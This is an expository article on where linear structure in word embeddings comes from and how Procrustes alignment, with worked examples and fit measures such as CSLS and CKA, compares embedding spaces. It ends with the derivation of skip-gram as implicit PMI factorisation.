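# Whether linear structure in word embeddings comes from the language or the training corpus, and what alignment tests show

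## Word embeddings, their linear structure and the question of its source

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary one vector, a list of usually a few hundred numbers. A program computes these numbers from text alone, using only a record of which words appear near which others. This text is called the corpus, and it might be the English Wikipedia, several billion words of news, or a scrape of the web. Even a very large corpus is only a sample of a language, with its own subjects, period and habits of phrase.

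Word embeddings are based on an idea from the 1950s, when linguists such as Harris and Firth proposed that words which often occur in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings. Rettenmeier's thesis *Word Embeddings* (2020), which studies how much embeddings change from one training run to the next, quotes Firth as saying that a word "is characterized by the company it keeps". Using one vector per word is a crude way to represent meaning, since the bank of a river and the bank that holds money get the same vector. Newer language models such as BERT compute a new vector for every occurrence of a word.

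Word embeddings have a geometry that surprised the people who first looked at it. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". The vectors for "man" and "woman" differ by roughly the same amount and in roughly the same direction as those for "king" and "queen". This is an example of linear structure, in which relations between words appear as nearly constant differences or directions. It appears in embeddings from different programs, texts and languages, and its source is still an open question.

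### Three ways of turning text into vectors

Every method here starts from co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear within a set distance of each other, typically five or ten words.

Word2vec is the program that made embeddings popular, and most studies use its skip-gram version. As Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, each word has two vectors, one for when it is the focus word and one for when it is a neighbour. The program moves through the corpus and adjusts the vectors of each focus word and neighbour slightly to raise their dot product (matching coordinates multiplied, then summed). For every real neighbour, it also draws a few random words and lowers their dot products with the focus word. At the end, it keeps only the focus vectors.

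GloVe counts first and fits afterwards. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, motivate it with the words ice and steam. In a corpus of six billion words, solid was 8.9 times as likely to appear near ice as near steam, and gas only 0.085 times as likely, while for water and fashion, which don't tell the two apart, the ratio stayed near one. So the ratios carry the meaning. The program builds the full table of counts *X* and looks for vectors that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

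*v*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ = log *X*ᵢⱼ

where *v*ᵢ is the vector of word *i*, *u*ⱼ the neighbour vector of word *j*, and *b*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ are a correction for each word. Rare pairs get less weight in the fit, and pairs that never occur get none. Pennington and colleagues chose the form deliberately, so that differences between vectors would encode ratios of this kind.

The third method, the reduced count table, is the oldest in spirit and involves no neural network. Make a table with a row for every word and a column for every possible neighbour, and fill each cell with the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair:

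PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ P(*w*, *c*) / ( P(*w*) P(*c*) ) ]

If two words each make up a thousandth of the text, the pair would occur by chance once in a million; if it actually occurs ten times as often, its PMI is log 10, about 2.3. Researchers usually set negative values to zero. The resulting table is very large and mostly empty. The one that Levy and Goldberg (2014) built for *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* had 189,533 rows and about four times as many columns, and the median word had nonzero values in only 415 of those columns. Singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra method, then reduces the columns to a few hundred while preserving as much of the table as possible. Each original column stands for a specific context, such as "crown, one word to the right". Dev (2020), in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations*, describes losing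 these interpretable coordinates as the tradeoff for compact vectors.

### The analogy test and what is wrong with it

Researchers normally measure how near two vectors are by their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths.

In the analogy test, a program is given three words and must find a fourth. For "man is to woman as king is to …", it computes king − man + woman and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. The answer counts as correct only if it is exactly queen. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, assembled 8,869 questions about meaning (capitals, currencies, family words) and 10,675 about grammar (plurals, tenses, comparatives).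 They wrote lists of word pairs by hand and then combined the pairs, so that 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions. Their skip-gram vectors answered 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions correctly. A year later Pennington and colleagues reached 75% overall with GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion words of web text. Random guessing would score close to zero, because the vocabulary contains hundreds of thousands of words.

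However, the search skips the three words in the question, so king, man and woman cannot be the answer. The 2013 paper mentions this exclusion in a parenthesis.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed the rule that excludes the question words from the possible answers. The nearest word to the computed point was then the third word of the question (king, in the example) 93% of the time and the second word (woman) another 5%. Adding the difference usually leaves the point close to the starting word, so under the rule the answer is often just that word's nearest neighbour. Linzen also tried a baseline that ignores the first two words and returns the nearest neighbour of the third, and it scored 70% on plurals. Even subtracting the difference instead of adding it got 45% of plurals right, because *bananas* is close to *banana* in either direction.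 Linzen concedes that a person solving the analogy would also rule out the question words, but building that exclusion into the scoring provides no evidence about the geometry of the vectors.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out the algebra. Leaving lengths aside, the score of the right answer in the example splits into three parts:

king · queen + (woman − man) · (queen − king) + (woman − man) · king

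Only the middle part measures whether the two differences are parallel, which is what the test is supposed to detect. The first part measures how alike king and queen are, and it was by far the largest. The last is the same for every candidate answer. On a broader question set of forty relations, word2vec scored 0.686 on inflections (plurals, verb endings) with the rule and 0.099 without it, while GloVe dropped from 0.645 to 0.224. The rule did not inflate scores on facts such as capitals and animal sounds, where word2vec scored about 0.2 either way, probably because some of those questions share an answer, which the rule then forbids.

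A high analogy score is therefore poor evidence of linear structure, but the structure may still exist, and Fournier and colleagues looked for it directly. They took the differences for all the pairs in a relation, such as Paris − France and Beijing − China, and measured how parallel they were. Then they scrambled the pairs, so that France went with Beijing, and measured again. This control matters because country names sit together in one region of the space and capitals in another, so any arrow from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, even when the pairing is wrong. The differences for some sets of deliberately mismatched words were more parallel than those for the true pairs.

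The pairing consistency score is the chance that the vector differences for two true word pairs are more parallel than those for two scrambled pairs, so 0.5 means no better than scrambled. Word2vec scored 0.851 on inflections and 0.679 on word formation (prefixes and suffixes), but only 0.559 on facts about the world and 0.539 on relations like synonymy and opposition. GloVe's scores were slightly higher and in the same order. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) also argues that the regularities are real but that the standard test measures them badly.

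In those scores, the relations that hold up best against the control are grammatical, and grammar is specific to a language. This ordering fits poorly with the popular view that the embedding has absorbed facts about the world, such as capitals and royal families.

### Why two embeddings cannot be compared number by number

Two programs can produce embeddings of the same vocabulary that are the same in every useful sense but have different numbers in their vectors for "king". Comparing those vectors number by number therefore doesn't show whether the embeddings are equivalent.

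A two-dimensional example shows why. If man is at (1, 0), woman at (1, 2), king at (4, 0) and queen at (4, 2), then king − man + woman is (4, 2), which is queen. Rotating the plane a quarter turn sends each point (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*), so man moves to (0, 1), woman to (−2, 1), king to (0, 4) and queen to (−2, 4). King − man + woman is now (−2, 4), which is still queen. The rotation changes every word's coordinates but preserves the relations between the words.

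The same holds in 300 dimensions. A rotation is a matrix *R* for which *RR*ᵀ is the identity (the definition lets in mirror flips, which do no harm here), so for any two word vectors written as rows,

(*vR*) · (*wR*) = *vRR*ᵀ*w*ᵀ = *v* · *w*

Rotating an embedding preserves dot products, so lengths, distances, angles and analogy answers all stay the same. Only properties tied to the axes change, such as the largest difference between two words on any single coordinate. Yin and Shen (2018), in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*, therefore treat two embeddings as essentially identical if rotating one gives the other.

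Skip-gram's objective depends on the vectors only through dot products between focus vectors and neighbour vectors. Applying the same rotation to both sets leaves the objective unchanged, so the text does not determine the orientation of the vectors. The orientation depends instead on the random starting values and random draws.

Dev, Hassan and Phillips (2018), in *Closed Form Word Embedding Alignment*, illustrate how poorly direct comparison between embeddings works. They trained GloVe and word2vec on the same 4.57 billion words of Wikipedia and compared the word similarities with human ratings of 353 word pairs. Within each embedding, the similarities correlated reasonably well with the ratings, at 0.62 for GloVe and 0.66 for word2vec. When they took one word's vector from one embedding and the other word's vector from the other, the correlation fell to 0.06 or less.

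There are two ways around this. Yin and Shen compare the full tables of dot products, which rotation doesn't change. The other way, called Procrustes alignment, is to find the rotation that brings one embedding closest to the other and measure the remaining mismatch. If there is none, every difference vector in one embedding has an exact counterpart in the other, so both have the same linear structure.

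### Where shared structure could come from

Two embeddings, made separately, turn out to match well after a rotation. What did they have in common that made them match?

The linear structure in word embeddings might come from the world. France and China each have a capital, and people writing in any language will mention this in sentences about governments and airports. The structure might also come from the language. English marks the past tense and the comparative in regular ways, and in nearly any English text an *-ed* form appears near different words than its stem does. A third possible source is the particular corpus. Pennington and colleagues found that GloVe did better on questions about meaning after training on 1.6 billion words of Wikipedia than on 4.3 billion words of news. They attributed this to the many questions about cities and countries, which Wikipedia covers thoroughly.

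It might also be the method. GloVe's designers built it to produce meaningful differences, so perhaps the linear structure is something the software adds. Levy and Goldberg tested this by running analogies on their count table with no reduction at all. Under the usual formula it trailed word2vec, 45% to 63% on the 2013 question set. Under a variant that multiplies similarities where the usual formula adds them, the two came out about level, 68% for the raw table and 67% for word2vec. They concluded that the embedding preserves patterns already present in the counts. (Both figures rely on the rule that excludes the question words, so they say more about the two representations' likeness than about parallel differences.)

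"Method" has to include the settings, though. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, found that changing a single setting often made more difference than changing the algorithm. Settings also mattered in Linzen's spaces. The same program on the same text scored 0.42 on American cities and states with a two-word window and 0.68 with a ten-word window, while the two-word window did better on some verb endings.

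The last candidate is chance. Two runs with the same text and settings but different random seeds (the numbers that fix the program's random choices) produce embeddings that differ by more than their orientation. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) measures this by counting how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours two runs share, which rotation doesn't affect. Rettenmeier trained more than 10,000 models in seven languages to study the effect. Chance can't explain why two embeddings agree, but it limits how closely they can agree even when everything else is equal. A mismatch between embeddings from two corpora therefore means little unless we know the mismatch between two runs on the same corpus.

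Each of the usual experiments holds some of these sources fixed and lets others vary.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Left to vary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random seeds | World, language, corpus, method | Chance | Rettenmeier: repeated runs on one Wikipedia |
| Same text, two methods | World, language, corpus | Method, chance | Dev and colleagues: GloVe and word2vec on Wikipedia |
| Two texts, one method | Language, method, much of the world | Corpus, chance | Dev and colleagues: GloVe on Wikipedia and on web pages |
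| Two languages, one method | Method, much of the world | Language, corpus, chance | Dev and colleagues: English and Spanish Wikipedia |

No row in the table changes only the language, because an embedding learns a language from a corpus, and switching from English to Spanish also changes the text. If the two embeddings match poorly, the languages may differ in structure, or the texts may cover different things. A good match is also ambiguous, because it may reflect similar content. The Spanish and English Wikipedias are both encyclopedias and describe many of the same people and places.

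## How one embedding space is rotated onto another and how the fit is scored

Procrustes alignment can make every comparison in the table above. It can rotate an embedding but not stretch or cut it, unlike the bandit of Greek myth it is named after, who stretched his guests or cut bits off them to fit his bed.

### Finding the best rotation

Let *A* be a matrix with one row per word from the first embedding, and let *B* hold the second embedding with the words in the same order. Then *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are two vectors for the same word. The aim is to find the rotation *R* that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

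Σ ‖*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ*R*‖²

A short calculation gives the best-fitting *R* exactly, even though in 300 dimensions *R* has 90,000 entries that must together satisfy *RR*ᵀ = *I*. Dev and colleagues describe the calculation for word embeddings as follows.

1. Compute *H* = Σ *b*ᵢᵀ*a*ᵢ. Each term is a square table of every coordinate of *b*ᵢ times every coordinate of *a*ᵢ, and *H* adds up these tables over all the words.
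2. Take the singular value decomposition *H* = *USV*ᵀ. Here *U* and *V* are rotations, and *S* is zero except for the non-negative numbers *s*₁, *s*₂, … on its diagonal, the singular values.
3. Set *R* = *UV*ᵀ.

To see why this works, multiply out the squared error. A rotation leaves lengths alone, so ‖*b*ᵢ*R*‖ is just ‖*b*ᵢ‖, and

Σ ‖*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ*R*‖² = Σ ‖*a*ᵢ‖² + Σ ‖*b*ᵢ‖² − 2 Σ *a*ᵢ · (*b*ᵢ*R*)

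Only the last sum depends on *R*, so the rotation with the smallest squared error also gives the largest summed dot product between matched vectors. If all the vectors have length 1, it also gives the largest average cosine similarity.

The last sum equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of *H*ᵀ*R*. Substitute *H* = *USV*ᵀ, and write *Z* for *U*ᵀ*RV*. A trace doesn't change when the factors inside it move round in a circle, so

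Σ *a*ᵢ · (*b*ᵢ*R*) = tr(*H*ᵀ*R*) = tr(*SZ*) = *s*₁*Z*₁₁ + *s*₂*Z*₂₂ + …

*Z* is a product of rotations, so it is also a rotation. Its rows have length 1, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum cannot exceed *s*₁ + *s*₂ + …. The sum reaches this maximum when *Z* is the identity matrix, which happens when *R* = *UV*ᵀ. The smallest possible squared error is then Σ‖*a*ᵢ‖² + Σ‖*b*ᵢ‖² − 2(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …), which can be calculated from the singular values without rotating anything.

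Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall (2019), in *A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm*, prove the result along these lines and also cover the case where reflections are forbidden. If the determinant of *UV*ᵀ is −1, the formula has produced a reflection, and reversing the sign of the column of *U* that goes with the smallest singular value gives the best rotation without one. Molecules need this correction because a protein differs from its mirror image, but word embeddings don't, since reflection preserves distances and analogies.

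Several fields solved the problem separately. Psychologists wanted to compare factor analyses of different groups of people, and Ten Berge lists five solutions published between 1952 and 1966. Embedding papers usually cite the last of these, by Peter Schönemann. Crystallographers had a solution by 1976. In photogrammetry, or measurement from photographs, the problem is called absolute orientation. Horn (1987) solved it in *Closed-form solution of absolute orientation using unit quaternions* to match models built from aerial photographs to map coordinates. His formula works only in three dimensions, so Dev and colleagues started from a version based on the singular value decomposition, which works in any number of dimensions.

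### A worked example

This example uses two embeddings of the same four words in two dimensions. The second is the first rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise, except that *queen* is at (−1, 3) instead of (−1, 4).

The four words contribute these tables to *H*, in the order man, woman, king, queen:

[[0, 0], [4, 0]] + [[−2, −1], [4, 2]] + [[0, 0], [16, 0]] + [[−4, −1], [12, 3]] = [[−6, −2], [36, 5]]

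The singular values of *H* are 36.87 and 1.14, and *UV*ᵀ is a clockwise turn of about 91.5 degrees.

| Word | *A* | *B* | *B* after rotation | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2.00, −0.05) | 2.83 | 0.05 |
| woman | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (2.03, 0.95) | 3.16 | 0.06 |
| king | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (4.00, −0.11) | 5.66 | 0.11 |
| queen | (4, 1) | (−1, 3) | (3.03, 0.92) | 5.39 | 0.98 |

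The usual summary of the last two columns is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared distance. It falls from 4.44 to 0.493.

A rotation of exactly 90 degrees would undo the original quarter turn and put *man*, *woman* and *king* precisely in place. The fitted rotation is a degree and a half larger, which brings *queen* slightly closer but introduces small errors for the other three words. This lowers the RMSE from the 0.5 it would be at 90 degrees. As a result, a word's leftover error doesn't reliably measure how much that word has changed, since *king* is off by 0.11 even though it didn't change. Among 100,000 words, one stray vector would hardly affect the rotation. A large group of words that all shifted the same way, as might happen when the corpus changes from an encyclopedia to news, could affect it considerably.

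### Scaling and centring

Different programs produce vectors of different typical lengths, so it often makes sense to let *B* grow or shrink as a whole before measuring the error. With the rotation in hand, the best scaling factor is

*s* = Σ *a*ᵢ · (*b*ᵢ*R*) / Σ ‖*b*ᵢ‖²

In the example this is 38.01 / 35, or 1.086, and the RMSE drops to 0.423.

The order of scaling and rotation does not affect the result. Dev and colleagues prove that multiplying every *b*ᵢ by *s* multiplies *H* by *s*, which changes only the singular values. *U* and *V* stay the same, so *R* does too.

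The drop from 0.493 to 0.423 is not evidence of a closer match, however. Fitting the scale can never raise the error, because a factor of 1 is always an option. In this example, scaling *B* up by 8.6% offsets part of the error in *queen*, even though *B* was not too small.

The scale factor also depends on which embedding is fitted to the other. Fitting *A* onto *B* gives 0.905, while fitting *B* onto *A* gives 1.086, whose inverse is 0.921. Horn pointed out this mismatch and proposed a symmetrical factor, the ratio of the two sets' root mean square sizes, which can be computed without knowing the rotation. Dev and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between GloVe and word2vec, with a factor of about 3 in one direction and 0.25 in the other.

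The remaining option is to shift one embedding. Schönemann and Carroll (1970), in *Fitting One Matrix to Another Under Choice of a Central Dilation*, fit the rotation, shift and scale together. Lawrence and colleagues show that the best shift always moves the average of one set of vectors to the average of the other. In practice, researchers therefore subtract each embedding's average vector (centring) before rotating. Unlike scaling, centring changes the rotation. In the example, the angle goes from 91.5 to 97.1 degrees and the RMSE without scaling becomes 0.415. The four words now rotate about their own midpoint, so the distance of *man* and *king* from the origin no longer keeps the angle steady.

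Centring word vectors moves the origin, which changes every dot product and cosine. Dev and colleagues mostly leave it out for that reason, having found that it made little difference. *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2018) sets all vector lengths to 1, centres the vectors, and sets the lengths to 1 again. When Dev and colleagues tried equal lengths, the aligned embeddings did slightly worse on similarity tests. They suggest that longer vectors tend to belong to words with more data, so giving those words more weight makes the fit more stable. Neither choice is wrong, but RMSEs from the two methods can't be compared with each other.

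### Why a rotation and not any linear map

When Tomas Mikolov's group first mapped one language's word vectors onto another's in 2013, they allowed any matrix. The best unrestricted matrix always fits the matched words at least as well as the best rotation, because rotations are among the matrices allowed. Most later work deliberately allows only rotations.

An unrestricted linear map can make two embedding spaces look more alike in structure than they are, because it can stretch some directions and shrink others. It keeps equal differences equal, so an exact parallelogram of king, queen, man and woman remains a parallelogram. But real word vectors never form exact parallelograms, and stretching changes how close to parallel two differences are, as well as which words are nearest neighbours. The map also has too much freedom. Given 300 or fewer matched words in 300 dimensions, none of them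 a linear combination of the others, some matrix sends every word exactly to its target, even if the targets are wrong translations. The resulting zero error would not be evidence of shared structure. A rotation preserves all distances, so it cannot fit arbitrary targets in this way.

In *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017) compare two embeddings to correct maps drawn without a compass, which differ only by an unknown rotation. Suppose *W* maps English vectors *x* into the Italian space and *Q* maps Italian vectors *y* back. The similarity of an English word and an Italian word should be the same in either space, so *y* · (*Wx*) = *x* · (*Qy*) for every pair, which makes *Q* the transpose of *W*. Mapping an English vector into the Italian space and back should also return the original vector, so *W*ᵀ*W*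 = *I*, and *W* is a rotation.

This is a good argument about what a translation map should be like, but it can't establish that two real embeddings differ by a rotation. Its second step assumes that the round trip works, and in real data it works only approximately.

The experimental support for restricting the map to a rotation is reasonably strong. Xing, Wang and colleagues argued for the restriction in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation* (2015). Smith and colleagues later compared the two kinds of map on the same English and Italian vectors, with a dictionary of 5,000 word pairs. On separate test words, the unrestricted map found the right Italian word 33.8% of the time and the rotation 36.9%. From Italian to English, the figures were 24.9% and 32.2%.

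The gap grew much larger when the dictionary was replaced with words spelled the same in both languages, such as *London* and *DNA*, some of which are false friends. The unrestricted map fell to 1% and 3%, while the rotation, with a better rule for picking the nearest word, reached 40% and 34%. That rule added only about five points with the proper dictionary, so most of the difference must come from the map.

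A similar result holds outside language. In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) retrained a film recommendation model on successive months of ratings and aligned each new version to an old one. The rotation recovered more of each film's most similar films than the best unrestricted map did. It also did better when a classifier trained on the old vectors predicted genres from the new ones.

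### Fitting a rotation without a dictionary

The three steps above need matched pairs of words. Within one language, each word is matched with itself. Across languages, the pairs can come from a seed dictionary, but alignment is also possible without one. The problem is then circular, because the three steps need a dictionary to find the rotation, and the rotation is needed to build a dictionary from each word's nearest neighbour in the other language. Diallo and Fürnkranz (2022), in *Unsupervised Alignment of Distributional Word Embeddings*, write the joint problem as minimising ‖*XQ* − *PY*‖² over a rotation *Q* and a reordering *P* of the words. There are too many reorderings to try them all, so every method needs a way to get a first guess.

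Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, learn the map between the two spaces by adversarial training. A small neural network is trained to distinguish target-language vectors from source-language vectors that the map has moved, while the map is trained to make the network misclassify them. After each step, a small correction pushes the map back towards a rotation. If the two clouds of points have the same shape, and that shape isn't too symmetrical, the network should do worst when the map has rotated one cloud onto the other correctly.

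The resulting alignment is rough, especially for rare words, whose vectors are noisy. So Conneau and colleagues take the most frequent words, keep only the pairs that are each other's nearest neighbours, and run the ordinary Procrustes calculation on them. From English to Spanish, this found the right word 81.7% of the time, against 81.4% for a rotation fitted on 5,000 known pairs. From English to Russian it did much worse than the fitted rotation, 44.0% against 51.7%. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) finds that the procedure depends on the two spaces being nearly isomorphic to start with and on the frequent words being reliable anchors.

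Artetxe and colleagues build a starting dictionary without adversarial training. For each word, they list its similarities to all the other words in its own language and sort the list from low to high. Sorting removes the link between each number and a particular word, so lists from different languages can be compared. The list for English *two* is similar to the one for Italian *due* but not to the one for *cane* (dog). Matching words by their lists gives a dictionary in which about 0.5% of the entries are correct. That is enough to start self-learning, which alternates between fitting a rotation to the current dictionary and using the rotation to make a new dictionary. To keep the process from settling on a poor answer, the program at first ignores a random 90% of the similarities in each round, then gradually ignores fewer.

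In one English–Italian test, the average cosine between true translations was 0.009 for a random solution, 0.112 for the initial guess and 0.582 for the best map fitted with a dictionary. With English and Finnish vectors trained on web text, the existing adversarial methods did not reach 2% accuracy in any of ten runs, while self-learning averaged 32.6%.

A more direct approach is to search for the matching itself. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, look for the pairing under which the similarity between two words in one language best agrees with the similarity between their partners in the other. They find this pairing without a rotation, for a part of the vocabulary small enough to compute, then fit a rotation to the pairs and use it to map the remaining words.

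Success without a dictionary is better evidence of shared geometry than success with one, because the matching can only have come from the shapes of the two spaces. Failure is much weaker evidence that the geometry differs. Self-learning aligned the same Finnish vectors that adversarial methods could not, so the earlier failures were failures of the search. The choice of corpora also matters. Artetxe and colleagues object that earlier tests relied on Wikipedia, which gives the method a cross-language signal that ordinary texts lack.

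### Scoring the fit

RMSE is the natural score because the rotation minimises it, but it is hard to interpret alone. Doubling the length of every vector in both embeddings doubles the RMSE, though the embeddings fit each other no worse. Lingoes and Schönemann (1974), in *Alternative measures of fit for the Schönemann-carroll matrix fitting algorithm*, objected that a raw error of this kind can't be used to tell whether *A* fits *B* better than it fits *C*, and proposed measures between 0 and 1 that don't depend on size. A simple way to remove the effect of size is to divide the squared error left after scaling by the target's total squared length. In the worked example, this gives 0.017 whichever embedding is fitted to the other, though the RMSE is 0.423 in one direction and 0.386 in the other. Dev and colleagues instead calibrated their RMSE values by adding known amounts of random noise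 to a copy of an embedding.

Cross-language studies mostly score the fit by translation retrieval, in which a source word's vector is rotated into the target space and the target words are ranked by their distance from it. Precision at 1 is the share of test words whose top-ranked candidate is a correct translation, and precision at 5 or 10 is the share with a correct translation in the top five or ten. Some authors instead use the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for a translation ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. The standard test in Conneau and colleagues' work has 1,500 source words and 200,000 candidates, so guessing would be right about once in 200,000 tries.

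Part of a retrieval score has nothing to do with the rotation. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions some vectors, called hubs, are the nearest neighbour of a great many others, and they crowd out the right answers. Conneau and colleagues correct for this with a score they call cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS):

CSLS(*x*, *y*) = 2 cos(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)

where *r* is a word's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. A hub is close to everything, so its *r* is large and it loses ground. With the rotation held fixed, the correction alone raised English-to-Spanish precision from 77.4% to 81.4%.

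The choice of test words matters at least as much. Smith and colleagues' final method scored 43% over words of all frequencies, and they reached 69% on common ones. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) object in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* that standard test dictionaries contain too many frequent words and names. Their own dictionary has 900 hand-translated pairs in three frequency bands and no names.

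### Measures that need no rotation

Other scores directly compare the distances between words in one embedding with those in the other. Vulić and colleagues use three of these scores to judge how close two spaces are to isomorphic.

Relational similarity is the simplest score. Given a set of translation pairs, it is the correlation between the cosines for every two English words and the cosines for their translations. Identical spaces score 1, and the four words in the worked example score 0.95.

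Eigenvector similarity compares two graphs, one per language, in which each frequent word is linked to its nearest neighbours. Each graph has a Laplacian, a matrix with each word's number of links on the diagonal and −1 wherever two words are linked. The eigenvalues of this matrix summarise the shape of the graph, such as how easily it separates into clusters. The score is the sum of squared differences between the k largest eigenvalues of the two graphs, where k is the smallest number that reaches 90% of the eigenvalue total in at least one graph. Despite the name, a lower score means more similar spaces.

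The Gromov–Hausdorff distance measures the worst mismatch between two clouds of points. For any rotation of one cloud onto the other, the mismatch is the largest distance from a point in either cloud to its nearest point in the other. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is the smallest mismatch that any rotation can achieve. Computing it exactly is impractical, so researchers use an approximation from topology. Because the distance depends on the largest gap, it is sensitive to a few odd words.

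Eigenvector similarity and the Gromov–Hausdorff distance are convenient because they don't use a dictionary, but for the same reason they don't measure whether words in corresponding positions are translations of each other. Vulić and colleagues warn that absolute values for different language pairs aren't directly comparable, and they use the scores to track how one pair changes as the training conditions change.

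Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is common in comparisons of layers in neural networks, is close kin to the Procrustes calculation. After centring both embeddings, it is

CKA = ‖*B*ᵀ*A*‖² / ( ‖*A*ᵀ*A*‖ · ‖*B*ᵀ*B*‖ )

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. *B*ᵀ*A* is the same matrix *H* as before. The best rotation's error depends on the sum of its singular values, and CKA on the sum of their squares, so CKA gives more weight to the few directions in which both embeddings vary most. It doesn't change under rotation or uniform scaling, and it is 1 for embeddings that differ only in those ways. The worked example gets 0.83. Two embeddings can have a high CKA because they agree on a handful of dominant directions while differing in the finer ones, where a particular relation such as plural or past tense may well lie.

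### Held-out words and shuffled pairs

A rotation in 300 dimensions has 44,850 degrees of freedom, about half as many as an unrestricted matrix. That is still enough to make the fit look better on its training pairs than on other words, so the rotation should be fitted on some word pairs and scored on others. Smith and colleagues fitted on 5,000 pairs and tested on 1,500, and Vulić and colleagues removed every test word from their training dictionaries. If the rotation has captured something general about the two spaces, it should also place the held-out words near their counterparts.

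Even on held-out words, two embeddings can align well for reasons that don't depend on which words are matched. For instance, if the vectors in each embedding all lean towards one side of the origin, any rotation that lines up the two leanings will reduce the error a lot. A shuffled control, adapted from Fournier and colleagues' scrambled pairs, checks for this by scrambling the matched words, then fitting and scoring again exactly as before. The difference between the real and shuffled scores is the part that depends on the word matching.

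In the worked example, rotation greatly reduces the error even when the words are paired wrongly. Suppose *man* is matched with *king*, *woman* with *queen*, and vice versa. The RMSE before rotation is 4.44, the same as for the true pairs, and the best rotation lowers it to 1.80. Most of the improvement from 4.44 to 0.493 for the true pairs therefore doesn't depend on matching the words correctly. If the program also centres the embeddings and allows reflections, both pairings reach 0.415, because the four words of *A* form a rectangle and swapping the royal words with the common ones only reflects it. Thousands of words in 300 dimensions have no such perfect symmetry, but small or very regular word sets, such as the twelve months or a few dozen country–capital pairs, can come close.

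The shuffled-pairs control matters more for some scores than for others. Precision at 1 on held-out words among 200,000 candidates is hard to inflate, because a rotation fitted to mismatched pairs will almost never rank the right word first. RMSE, average cosine and CKA lack this protection. With far fewer words than dimensions, even two sets of random vectors get a CKA near 1, because the vectors within each set are almost at right angles to one another. Shuffling the pairs leaves that score near 1, which shows that it does not depend on which words are paired.

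### When similar dot products guarantee a good rotation

If two embeddings have identical tables of dot products, which is what Yin and Shen compare, a perfect rotation exists. Maystre and colleagues worked out what happens when the tables are only approximately the same. Let *δ*² be the average squared difference between corresponding dot products, over all pairs of words, and let *D* be the number of dimensions. Then after the best rotation

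average of ‖*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ*R*‖² ≤ √(2*D*) · *δ*

The proof represents each embedding by the matrix square root of its table of dot products, which doesn't depend on the embedding's orientation. An existing inequality shows that if the tables are close, so are their square roots, and a further step turns this into a statement about rotations. Earlier bounds depended on the smallest singular value of the data or grew with the number of words, but this one does neither and doesn't require centring. Maystre and colleagues also construct a case where the two sides of the bound are equal, so it can't be improved without assuming more about the data.

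For word embeddings the guarantee holds but is loose. With 300 dimensions, √(2*D*) is about 24.5. Two unrelated sets of random unit vectors in that space have a *δ* of about 0.08, which gives a bound of 2, the average squared distance between unit vectors at right angles. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the dot products agree better than they would by chance. To guarantee an average squared distance of at most 0.1, they must agree to within about 0.004. Actual fits can be far better than the bound. In the worked example, the bound allows an average squared error of 4.9, and the rotation achieves 0.24.

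## What co-occurrence theory predicts

A rotation can closely match two embeddings if their tables of dot products nearly agree. Since 2014, theorists have traced those dot products to the corpus. In skip-gram, and to a fair approximation in GloVe, the vectors compress the corpus's co-occurrence counts.

### Skip-gram as a compressed count table

*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) derives the dot products that optimize skip-gram's training objective. Skip-gram learns to tell real word pairs from random ones, with *k* random neighbours for every real one. It estimates the probability that a pair is real as σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where *x* is the dot product of the focus vector and the neighbour vector.

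Suppose the corpus has *N* pairs in total, that *w* and *c* occur in #(*w*) and #(*c*) of them, and that they occur together #(*w*, *c*) times. Then *w* and *c* come up #(*w*, *c*) times as a real pair and about *k* · #(*w*)#(*c*)/*N* times as a random one. Their contribution to the objective is

#(*w*, *c*) · log σ(*x*) + *k* · #(*w*)#(*c*)/*N* · log σ(−*x*)

This is largest when σ(*x*) equals the share of those appearances that are real, which makes eˣ the ratio of real appearances to random ones:

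*x* = log [ #(*w*, *c*) · *N* / ( #(*w*)#(*c*) ) ] − log *k* = PMI(*w*, *c*) − log *k*

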